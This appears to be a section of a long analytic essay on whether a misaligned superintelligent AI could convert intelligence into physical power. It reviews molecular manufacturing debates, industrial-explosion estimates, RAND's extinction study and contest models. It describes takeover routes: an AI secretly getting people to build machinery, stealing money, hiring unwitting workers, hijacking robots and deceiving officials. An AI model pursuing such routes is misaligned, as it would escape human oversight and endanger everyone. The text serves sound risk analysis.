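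Living things are also short of some elements that replicators would need. The diamond-like machine parts in Drexler's later designs contain about 4 to 8% sulphur by weight, whereas the human body contains 0.2%. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a better design might need less.

Replicators could live on sunlight instead, but airborne ones would stop multiplying exponentially once there were enough of them to shade each other. Freitas calculated that rock-eating replicators spread over all the world's land would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of everything alive, even if they captured 30% of the sunlight.

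He considered waste heat a tighter limit. Building replicators releases heat, and the Earth can lose extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more of it into space. If the last doubling releases an amount of heat *E*, and the surface temperature must not exceed *T*, then that doubling must take at least

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S).

Here *R* is the Earth's radius, *S* is the heat arriving from the Sun, σ is a physical constant, and ε measures how well the surface radiates. The table gives Freitas's results for two levels of energy use.

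| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C of warming) | About 20 months | About 14 hours |
| 27°C | About 4 months | About 3 hours |
| 100°C | About 12 days | About 17 minutes |

Freitas thought the higher energy use was far more likely and knew of no design that could achieve the lower. He concluded that people could detect fast replicators by their heat and would have time to respond to slow ones.

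The limit applies late, however. In one of his examples, replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds start to slow down only when they together weigh about 50 million tonnes. If nothing else held them back, a single replicator could multiply to that mass in under three hours. McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, also disputed the assumption that all the heat would constrain the spread.

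Another objection was that the defences Freitas proposed, which included microscopic robots inspecting living cells all over the world, would be among the most sophisticated uses of the technology imaginable. Hal Finney, a contributor to the same online discussions, pointed out that replicators could destroy the world long before anyone had built such a system, and Yudkowsky (2000) agreed in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. This is a good objection if an accident or attack happens early in the technology's development, but a weaker one if advanced defences already exist.

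A replicator that can live anywhere may have to reproduce slowly. Szabo suggests in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that generality and speed probably involve a basic trade-off. Bacteria divide quickly but depend on other organisms around them, while lichens, perhaps the simplest living things that can support themselves, grow slowly.

These limits rule out a planet made of replicators, but an AI would need far less. If manufacturing takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, a one-gigawatt power station could supply the energy to make about 860 tonnes of machinery a day. Growth would then be steady rather than exponential, but the AI could still acquire a lot of equipment quickly if nobody cut off the power.

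### Rapid infrastructure

In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that molecular manufacturing would serve as rapid infrastructure, his term for fast, large-scale means of changing the world. He reasoned that the technology's basic operations would be fast and that atoms are a ready supply of identical, precisely shaped parts.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI thinks far faster than people but at first can act only through them. It works out how to design simple molecular machinery and gets people to make it without their knowing what it is for. Each set of machines then helps to build a better one, until the AI no longer needs human help. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week. An AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person would do the equivalent of about 19,000 years of human thinking in that time.

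Until the machines exist, the AI has to wait for deliveries and for people to finish their work. Afterwards, it can act at its own pace. It would not need to threaten anyone, bargain or build an army of robots, because nobody could respond in time. In this scenario, the AI's ability gives it physical power, which is why Yudkowsky thought that human society might not restrain it.

He presented the week as something he imagined and admitted that he did not know the best route. He compared the task to breaking into a computer by combining several small weaknesses, with the AI trying another path whenever one was blocked. He also noted that other rapid infrastructure would work. An objection to one kind of molecular machine therefore doesn't refute the general claim, but anyone making that claim still needs to give an example that works.

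The scenario began with an AI solving the protein folding problem. In 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape, but six years later molecular manufacturing had not followed. AlphaFold 2 was a tool for a single task, not an agent trying to complete the rest of the plan, so this is little evidence of what such an agent could do. It does show that the folding problem was only one of many obstacles.

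### From free replicators to fixed factories

Drexler's 1986 book treated replicators that could live in the open as a possible danger, but the one he used to calculate how fast they could multiply floated in a bottle of chemicals. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a later version that multiplies in a special chemical bath that supplies what it needs. Designers then moved away from free-floating machines altogether. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a sealed manufacturing system, possibly small enough to fit on a desktop. It would take in simple chemicals such as natural gas, propane or acetylene, and need electricity and cooling.

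*Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Chris Phoenix and Drexler, made the case for this change. It argued that systems without self-replicating machines would be simpler and more efficient, as Drexler explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004). A factory whose machines are fixed in place has no need to move about, find its own food or evolve, and like a car factory, it could not escape and eat a forest. The paper held that people could still build a free-living replicator, but with great difficulty and little benefit, and it recommended banning such machines. Drexler also complained that fear of grey goo had distracted people from more serious matters, such as competition between countries.

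Freitas had already written that replicators able to consume the biosphere were highly unlikely to arise by accident, because they would be so hard to design. Fixed factories reduce the risk of an accident further but do much less to prevent deliberate use. Phoenix and Drexler thought weapons were a greater concern than runaway replicators, because weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract funding.

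A fixed factory can still multiply if someone orders it to make the parts of another factory. Freitas cites a calculation by Drexler that a molecular manufacturing system could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, the same time as the 1986 replicator. An AI that controlled such a system could expand as fast as it could obtain chemicals and electricity and assemble the parts. The change of design matters to the argument mainly because it makes the AI easier to stop. People could cut off a factory's power or fuel, whereas a replicator that lived on sunlight and air would have no supply line to cut.

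### The dispute over whether it can work

The best-known critic of Drexler's plan was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry. In 2001 he raised two objections to machines that place atoms one at a time. The "fat fingers" problem is that a reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and there isn't room for enough fingers to control them all. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom may bond to the finger moving it and fail to come off.

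Drexler replied, in an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would carry reactive molecules to the right place, where they would bond through ordinary chemistry. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already do precise molecular work without fingers.

Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison but used it to argue against him. He argued that controlling a reaction takes something very much like an enzyme, and that the enzymes known to chemists need water. A system that worked in water, he said, could not make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his proposal used neither enzymes nor a liquid. Rigid machinery would prevent unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were in position.

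Drexler and Smalley disagreed about whether mechanical positioning could replace what an enzyme does. General arguments couldn't settle this, because living cells show only that molecular machines can work in water. Drexler's supporters complained that Smalley had attacked a design Drexler never proposed. That complaint is fair about Smalley's objection to the fingers, but it doesn't answer his question about enzymes, which was the better point.

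The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government, reviewed the subject in 2006. It found that people could calculate what such systems might do in theory, but could not reliably predict their range of reactions, speed, or error rates. It recommended funding researchers who could connect experiments to the theory. The review neither endorsed Drexler's plan nor declared it impossible.

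The blogger bhauth extended the chemical case in *grey goo is unlikely*, a 2023 post. It is about free-living machines that would outperform bacteria, and several of its objections concern diamond:

- Placing carbon atoms on diamond takes very reactive ingredients and a high vacuum, which a microscopic machine could not maintain while moving material in and out.
- Once the atoms are in place, nothing can remove them at low temperature, so a machine with a diamond shell could not easily open it to reproduce.
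- Enzymes have to change shape to work, and at room temperature they shake too violently for a rigid arm to position anything with them.

According to bhauth, the mechanical arms would add nothing useful if the machine needed enzymes anyway, and living things already do almost everything valuable that chemistry allows at these temperatures.

One reader replied that researchers have simulated rigid tools that look nothing like enzymes, and asked what was wrong with those. Another objected that the post considers one solution to each problem and shows that it causes another problem, but doesn't consider designs that change several things at once. The vacuum objection also applies much less to a fixed factory, which could sit inside an ordinary vacuum chamber, so the post is stronger evidence against grey goo than against nanofactories.

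### The "diamondoid bacteria" investigation

Yudkowsky has more recently described "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that grow on sunlight and air, spread around the world and then kill people. The phrase prompted a computational physicist, titotal (2023), to investigate it in detail in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. It turned out to have no scientific history, but scientists had tried to build structures from diamond-like materials by mechanical placement, a technique they call mechanosynthesis.

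Freitas and Merkle led the main attempt, the Nanofactory Collaboration. As titotal recounts, the group planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis, use it to build complex structures, run many tools in parallel and finally build a nanofactory. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

In one of their papers, they simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to bond to the pair, press it onto the surface, and then break its own bond without pulling the pair away. In the simulation, a version containing germanium failed four times out of five, and one containing silicon failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium version worked every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found this surprising, but a reader suggested that the first calculation had left out the energy of the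 atoms' vibrations. The first paper also found that two tools would tend to fuse if they met, which would make it hard to run many side by side.

Only one experimental team joined the project. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had previously been a critic. The team gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond's surface is so hard to image that only one group had ever managed it, so the researchers could not have told whether they had placed an atom correctly. They moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch.

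titotal guessed that at the current rate of research molecular manufacturing would take at least 60 years, if it ever happened. AI might speed up some calculations, but accurate simulations can take weeks even on supercomputers, and experimenters still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed. Building robots to do all this would be a huge project in itself, and the AI could not use molecular manufacturing for it.

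Some readers objected that the investigation considered only the next decade or so and assumed no intelligence explosion, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about a superintelligence. Another objection was that a patient AI might wait weeks for a simulation. Both objections are reasonable, but neither shows that a superintelligence could do without experiments. Another reader saw a circular problem, in that inventing molecular manufacturing might take more computing power than exists now, and molecular manufacturing might be the way to get that power.

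Readers also argued about how much refuting one example should weaken the argument. One imagined a passenger, Alice, who keeps warning that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, Alice says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She might be right, but the other passengers should trust her warning somewhat less. Someone replied that the real warning was about a saboteur, and that the boilers were only one thing he might attack. The first reader's point still holds, because Alice presumably chose the example she found most convincing.

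### Experiments in 2026

titotal described the field in 2023 as fairly dead, with nobody having placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond. Two sets of experiments from 2026 make that description out of date, though they used silicon surfaces rather than diamond. Both used an "inverted" form of scanning tunnelling microscopy. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface and can image or push single atoms. In the inverted form, specially made molecules serve as the tools.

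*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Kirby, 2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface, both singly and in patterns. It also reports adding more pairs to some of these to build short carbon chains one bond at a time. Earlier work had demonstrated single operations of this kind but had not combined them to build larger structures.

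*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports adding carbon atoms to a clean silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it, at chosen positions. It describes the results as the first demonstrations of an emerging ability to control such reactions in three dimensions. Both papers are preprints, released before peer review, and their claims would be more secure if another laboratory repeated the work.

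If the results hold up, they weaken Smalley's objection by showing that a tool other than an enzyme can deposit its cargo and release it, at least for a few reactions on one kind of surface. The experiments would then complete roughly the first stage of the Nanofactory Collaboration's plan on silicon and begin the second. They did not produce a working machine part, let alone a machine that could make another.

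Speed is also a problem. Even if a microscope could place one atom every second without a mistake, it would need about 32 years to assemble the billion atoms in Drexler's replicator. Matching his 1,000 seconds would require a tool a million times faster, or a million tools working at once. Drexler expected tiny arms to be fast because they have so little distance to cover, but someone has to build the first ones with large, slow equipment.

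A superintelligence might find a much shorter route to molecular manufacturing than human researchers have. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists nanotechnology, along with bioweapons and drone swarms, among the destructive technologies that rapid AI progress might bring. But the Nottingham team gave up on diamond because of an obstacle that the simulations had not revealed, and an AI relying on simulations could run into similar ones. Until it had working molecular machines, it would probably need a well-equipped laboratory and people or robots to run it.

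## Other routes to physical power and the obstacles to them

Without molecular manufacturing, the argument loses its fastest route to physical power, but an AI might still gain control of ordinary machines, materials and energy by buying them, persuading people to hand them over, or seizing them. One working route is enough to support the premise that an AI could gain far more power than humans, although a slow route would give people more time to notice and respond.

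### Money and human helpers

An AI can give instructions without having a body. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) described a powerful AI that could order materials, direct people and run laboratory equipment through a computer. Some people already work this way. An engineer can email drawings to a workshop abroad, pay by bank transfer and never meet the machinist who makes the part.

The AI could get money by selling its work, as Karnofsky expected the millions of AI copies in his scenario to do, or by stealing. The Existential Risk Observatory suggested in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that an AI might hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever tasks it needed done.

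If an AI divided its plan into ordinary jobs, the workers it hired would be less likely to refuse than soldiers in a coup, because most would have no reason to. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what he is doing, but a warehouse worker rarely knows what a crate is for. However, workers who don't know the purpose of a job can't tell when the plan has gone wrong or work around a part that fails to arrive.

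Money is also of limited use against determined resistance, because banks can freeze accounts and suppliers can cancel orders. An AI with only money and hired helpers might become as powerful as a large company, but like a large company, it would depend on people who could stop working for it.

### Robots that build factories

Robots could replace the staff, but there are still few of them. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were produced in 2025, with production doubling every six months. At that pace, production would reach about 500,000 a year in two and a half years. That is the current ceiling, set mainly by a precise type of gear unit, though Epoch expects it to rise. At 500,000 a year, building one robot for each of the world's five billion people of working age would take 10,000 years.

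An AI might also take over robots bought for other purposes. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has warned that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and thinks existing security practices would help if people applied them properly.

Growth would be much faster if robots built the factories that made more robots. Forethought's 2025 analysis of this possibility, which it calls an "industrial explosion", describes three phases:

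| Phase | Forethought's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems direct human workers | Physical output rises about tenfold within a few years |
| Robots and factories reproduce without human workers | Industry doubles about once a year at first |
| Manufacturing becomes atomically precise | Machines copy themselves in days or weeks |

The last phase is molecular manufacturing under another name, so only the first two are relevant to someone who doubts that it will ever work. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits natural resources would impose. They think the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

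Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure of roughly a year using input-output tables for American industry. These tables record how much each industry buys from the others, such as how much steel lorry makers buy. One can use them to estimate how quickly industry could reproduce itself if labour were free and its output went into building more industry.

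Suppose a group of factories costs $100 million to build and makes goods worth $150 million a year, with $50 million of that going to materials and replacing worn-out parts. At present, wages and the owners' spending would take most of the remaining $100 million. If robots did all the work and the owners reinvested everything, the factories could pay for a second set within a year. By contrast, an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

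How soon such growth would make one side dominant depends on that side's starting point. The table shows a hypothetical case in which one side's industry doubles every year while everyone else's grows by 3%.

| Starting share of world industry | Time until it exceeds everyone else's combined |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 3 years |
| 1% | About 7 years |
| 0.001% | About 17 years |

A large country, or an AI that had taken control of one, could therefore overtake the rest of the world within a few years. An AI that began with a few secret workshops would need much longer, and would find it hard to hide its mines, power stations and factories. It would probably do better to let people build the factories for profit, then take control of them itself later.

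The estimates apply only once AI systems can do people's mental work and robots can do their physical work. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with Binder, presents annual doubling as holding even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Binder does not regard scarce raw materials as a hard barrier, though he accepts that thermodynamics limits the speed of growth. But input-output tables describe industries growing at ordinary rates and group many products together, so they could easily miss a shortage of one essential part, such as the gear units in Epoch's figures. Annual doubling is a reasonable estimate of what industry could do if nothing ran short, but a real expansion would probably stall several times while suppliers caught up.

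### RAND's study of human extinction

Existing weapons and industries might let an AI do enormous harm without any such expansion. RAND examined the most extreme possibility, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explained it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove it.

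The researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilization if anyone survived. A convincing scenario would have refuted their hypothesis, but failing to find one would not have proved it, because they might have overlooked one.

Vermeer's team considered nuclear war first. An AI might cause one if a government gave it a role in nuclear weapons decisions, if it deceived the people who make those decisions, or if it gained unauthorised control of the systems involved. The team thought that some people would probably survive even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to target everyone or contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could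 wipe out humanity* (2025), the report found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons.

The team took engineered pandemics more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Isolated communities would also cut themselves off, so an AI would have to find and kill the survivors another way. The researchers could not rule out extinction by this route or determine whether it was likely.

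Of the scenarios considered, malicious geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to cause harm, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team found that ordinary carbon dioxide emissions would leave some places habitable, but that much stronger greenhouse gases, made on an industrial scale, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report called this a "true extinction threat" but said it was unclear how an AI would help bring it about. Someone would have to run a large chemical industry without international monitors discovering its purpose.

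In all three scenarios, RAND concluded that an AI would need four things:

- The aim of causing human extinction.
- Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
- The ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection.
- The ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will create an AI with them, perhaps unintentionally. Today's systems seem to fall well short. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged them incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The Axios article lists access to real-world systems among the areas where they would need to improve greatly. Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the danger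 is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics, and investing in AI safety research.

RAND based its requirement that an AI aim at extinction on the particular threats it studied, so the requirement does not necessarily contradict the claim that a misaligned goal can be dangerous without malice. Nuclear war or a pandemic would leave scattered survivors, whom someone would then have to hunt down. Geoengineering with greenhouse gases might leave no survivors, but the report held that no one could carry it out on that scale unintentionally. Other threats might not require the aim of extinction. If an AI covered all the world's farmland with solar panels, people would starve even if the AI did not aim to kill them. An AI could also aim at extinction as a means to something else.

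A more serious obstacle is that an AI would have to survive without people to maintain the systems it runs on. According to the report, the infrastructure AI now depends on would "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died in the pandemic scenario. An AI that could not replace power-station workers would therefore have reason to keep them alive, whatever it thought of them. Robots that could maintain power stations and computers would remove that reason, so industrial automation matters even to an AI that relies on existing weapons.

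The Existential Risk Observatory objected that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take control. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control, the Observatory argued, an AI could cause human extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked. The Observatory also saw no reason for an advanced AI to limit itself to the three threats RAND had chosen.

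A reader replied that this changed the question, because RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction, and that critics ought to name a method RAND had missed. The reader is right about the study's scope, but the argument about misaligned goals concerns any harm that people could not undo, including permanent loss of control. The Dutch example shows that surrender can involve far fewer deaths than extermination. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the Dutch faced an army that had already invaded and could bomb more cities. An AI would first have to acquire comparable force and convince people that it would use it.

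### Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Each of these routes assumes that an AI could turn its ability into control over people or things. Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size gave humans vastly more power than other apes. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since elephants are far more intelligent than mice but don't rule over them.

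He also accuses Bostrom of treating high intelligence as near-omnipotence. In Bostrom's scenarios, one machine quickly develops technology and manipulative abilities that let it defeat eight billion people trying to avoid extermination.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom made no such claim. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has many limits, and an AI could have the same kind of advantage over humans without being omnipotent. The reply also argues that comparisons between mammals are a poor guide because AI could differ from people in ways that animals never differ from one another, such as by thinking a million times faster. MIRI suggests that someone who travelled a thousand years into the past with any modern knowledge and technology they wanted might conceivably achieve dominant wealth and power.

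The time traveller would bring modern equipment as well as knowledge, which is a great advantage. Someone who arrived with only a good memory of physics would need years to get pure copper wire. Early humans were in a similar position. They had brains about as large as ours for tens of thousands of years before they farmed or built cities, and they gained most of their power over other species gradually, through language, tools and knowledge that each generation passed on.

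Human history therefore supports both sides to some extent. It shows that intelligence can eventually give one species power over the rest. Davis's comparison with elephants does not refute this, since elephants have neither hands nor writing. But history also shows that intelligence needs other things to work with, which can take a very long time to build up. An AI would not have to repeat the whole process, because humanity's accumulated knowledge and much of its equipment would already exist. However, it would face opponents who, unlike chimpanzees, could see what was happening and organise against it.

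MIRI's reply concedes that if some discovery required a huge particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it might limit an AI more than its thinking speed did, and the AI would be easier to monitor. It argues that people should neither assume such obstacles exist nor rely on them.

### What intelligence needs to work with

Amodei suggests measuring the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much difference it makes to a particular task to be a little smarter. He compares this to an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots if it has run out of planes. His list of what might hold back a very intelligent AI has five items:

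- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, machinery and people respond only so fast, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out some ways of doing things.
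- Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Slow experiments limit how much time an AI can save by thinking faster. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments in sequence, each lasting a month, and researchers think for a month before each one. The project takes 40 months. An AI that did the thinking instantly would still need 20 months. To finish sooner, it would have to learn the same things from fewer rounds of experiments, perhaps by running many at once. If it needed only four rounds, it would finish in four months.

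Amodei expects intelligence to overcome many of these obstacles in the long run, even if none disappears completely. Biologists might replace slow animal tests with tests on cells in a dish, or an AI might help build instruments to collect missing data. He also argues that experiments have not always been the main constraint on biology. Researchers had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of discoveries of this importance tenfold or more.

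This is a reasonable case for faster science, but missed opportunities are easier to find in hindsight. The example shows that people can be late to find good ideas, but it is weak evidence about how many others remain to be found. Amodei's estimate also concerns discoveries, and someone would still have to manufacture whatever an AI invented.

A misaligned AI that ignored legal and ethical constraints would face fewer delays from them. It might experiment on people without asking, whereas a well-behaved AI would wait for permission to begin a clinical trial. But people might try to stop the misaligned AI once they found out. Amodei leaves such cases aside because his essay is about what well-behaved AI could achieve.

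Data could also limit how able an AI becomes. Some critics of the intelligence explosion think that an AI cannot become good at most jobs without practice, and that AI companies would need years or decades to record enough examples of people doing them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines several versions of this objection and concludes that missing data would slow AI progress but probably not stop it from accelerating. Lack of practice could still be a particular problem for an AI that wanted to seize power, because nobody can rehearse the takeover of a country in realistic conditions without revealing the plan, whereas a programmer can test code thousands of times.

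### Chaos and the game of pinball

No agent, however intelligent, can predict a chaotic system for long, because tiny errors in measuring the system's present state grow until they make the prediction useless. Heninger (2023) worked out an example for the research group AI Impacts in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. He imagines three disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. The player tries to keep a ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

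Suppose that the player knows the ball's direction perfectly, but that its position is uncertain by a tiny distance *d*. The error grows as follows:

1. Two possible paths a distance *d* apart strike the disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is round, its surface is tilted differently at each point, by an angle of at least *d*/*R*.
2. A bounce doubles the difference in angle, so the two paths now separate at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*.
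3. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the paths are at least (2*L*/*R*) × *d* apart. With these measurements, that is 5*d*.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, and after *n* bounces it is at least

5^n × *d*.

| Bounces | Error if *d* is the width of an atom | Error if *d* is a tenth of a millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm | 0.1 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm | 6 cm |
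| 8 | 0.04 mm | Prediction has failed |
| 12 | 2.4 cm | Prediction has failed |

After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown larger than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Measuring the ball's position more precisely would not help, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle its velocity would become less certain, and the prediction would fail after a similar number of bounces. Heninger concludes that a superintelligence with better cameras and machine tools might beat people at predicting the eighth bounce, but could not predict much further. Reducing the initial error a millionfold, from a tenth of a millimetre to the size of an atom, lets the player predict fewer than nine more bounces.

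Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim for a ramp that scores well, and get the ball back at the flippers. They keep it away from the disks because they can't predict what will happen there. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill and pushes players towards the predictable parts of the table. Their play also shows that an agent can often control an outcome by avoiding a chaotic system it can't predict. Feedback can help too, as when a pilot who can't predict each gust of wind corrects the aircraft's course after it.

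Chaos therefore hinders elaborate plots most. If human affairs are as sensitive to small errors as the pinball is, a plan that depended on how dozens of people would react to one another over several years might fail however intelligent the planner was. Heninger's calculation can't show whether human affairs are that sensitive. A plan that relied on having far more robots than anyone else would need much less foresight. Chaos would also hinder the defenders' predictions as well as the attacker's.

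### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that more capable AI must become more powerful. They treat the step from capability to power as something people can influence. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish considers this their main disagreement with people who worry about superintelligence. If capability leads almost inevitably to power, safety depends on people keeping control of very powerful systems; otherwise, it depends much more on the institutions, incentives and regulations that determine what an AI is allowed to do.

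Their distinction resembles the argument's distinction between ability and power. An AI that gives excellent advice about running a power station doesn't have power over the station if an engineer must approve each change. It gains some power if the owner connects it directly to the controls.

But owners often have good reasons to do so. An engineer who approves every change costs money and may react too slowly. dkalish argues that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will speed up the adoption of AI. Power could then pass to AI systems through many ordinary business decisions, without any AI having to seize it. Narayanan and Kapoor have identified a place where people could intervene, but that doesn't mean people will. Their view also applies more easily to AI systems that wait for someone to grant them access than to one that can break into computers and take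 it.

### Losing to moves that no one can foresee

Critics can find an obstacle in each route. Proponents reply that a superintelligence might use a method no human has thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the conflict to a game of chess against a modern program, which easily beats the world's best players. An amateur can confidently predict that he will lose to such a program, but not which moves will beat him. If he could always predict the program's next move, he could play as well as it does.

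AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that the book calls loss of control the "one easy call" about superhuman AI. Yudkowsky has imagined sending the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. People might build one from detailed instructions, but the cold air would surprise them because they would not know the physical laws behind it.

These comparisons show that not being able to name a method is weak evidence that none exists. RAND's study is open to this objection, since its researchers could test only the scenarios they could imagine. But people can predict the result of a chess game without foreseeing the moves only because they have a great deal of evidence about how strong the players are. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, gives a player's expected score as

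expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where *D* is the number of points by which the opponent's rating is higher. A player rated 800 points below a program should score about 1%, counting a draw as half a win. The ratings come from the results of a great many games. Nobody has comparable results for contests between humanity and a superintelligence, so the confidence that people have about chess does not carry over automatically.

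Chess also gives both sides equal pieces, whereas an AI without robots or weapons would start with far less than humanity has. A grandmaster who started with an extra queen would expect to beat even the best program. The AI would need enough extra skill to outweigh its lack of resources, or it would have to gain resources before anyone realised that a contest had begun. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably answer that people might hand over those resources because a capable AI would be so useful.

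Any list of routes to physical power may be incomplete, because a superintelligence might find methods that people haven't foreseen. That possibility alone isn't enough to estimate how likely an AI is to gain such power, because someone could use the same reasoning to defend almost any claim about what a superintelligence might do. An AI would also still have to obey physical laws, although people could be wrong about what those laws permit.

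### Which obstacles delay an AI and which cap its power

An obstacle that only delays an AI protects people if they use the time well. An obstacle that caps its power would protect them permanently if the cap is low enough.

| Obstacle | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Slow experiments | Delay, since better methods can reduce the number of rounds but each round takes some time |
| Missing data | Delay in most cases, because an AI could collect more, though it can't rehearse some events |
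| Too few robots and factories | Delay of years or decades, depending on how much industry the AI starts with |
| Dependence on human workers | A cap until machines can do their jobs, and a delay after that |
| Chaos | A permanent cap on prediction, but not on force |
| Energy, heat and other physical limits | A permanent cap, but a very high one |

Physical limits alone would offer little protection. The Sun supplies the Earth with several thousand times as much energy as people use. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would take about twelve years to reach even that level, and an AI could overpower humanity with a small fraction of that energy.

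Dependence on human workers is the lowest cap in the table. How long it protects people depends largely on how quickly companies automate those workers' jobs, which companies are already trying to do to save on wages.

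## Whether rivals and institutions would still hold a strong agent back

An AI that no longer needed human workers could still meet resistance from governments, companies and other AIs. Whether they could stop it would depend on how strong it was compared with them. A single machine gun might have won a medieval battle, but it would make little difference in a modern one, because the other side would have machine guns too. Similarly, an AI that was skilled at breaking into computers would be much less dangerous if well-behaved AIs had already fixed the security flaws it would have used.

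### A model of contests

Economists often describe a contest with a simple formula. If an agent with strength *x* faces opponents with strength *y*, its chance of winning is

P = x^m / (x^m + y^m).

The economist Gordon Tullock used it to study how people compete for favours from governments. Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns are contests of the same general kind.

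The exponent *m* measures how reliably greater strength brings victory. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes contests with a low *m* as "noisy", meaning that luck often decides them. With a very high *m*, the stronger side almost always wins. When *m* is 1, the contest is like a raffle in which each side holds one ticket for every unit of strength.

| Agent's strength compared with its opponents' | Chance of winning, *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 4 |
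|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.000000000001 |
| Half | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Twice | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Ten times | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |

A lone criminal has at most a thousandth of a whole society's strength, and so has almost no chance of winning an open contest against it. Proponents of the argument about misaligned goals say that an AI might not be so much weaker than society.

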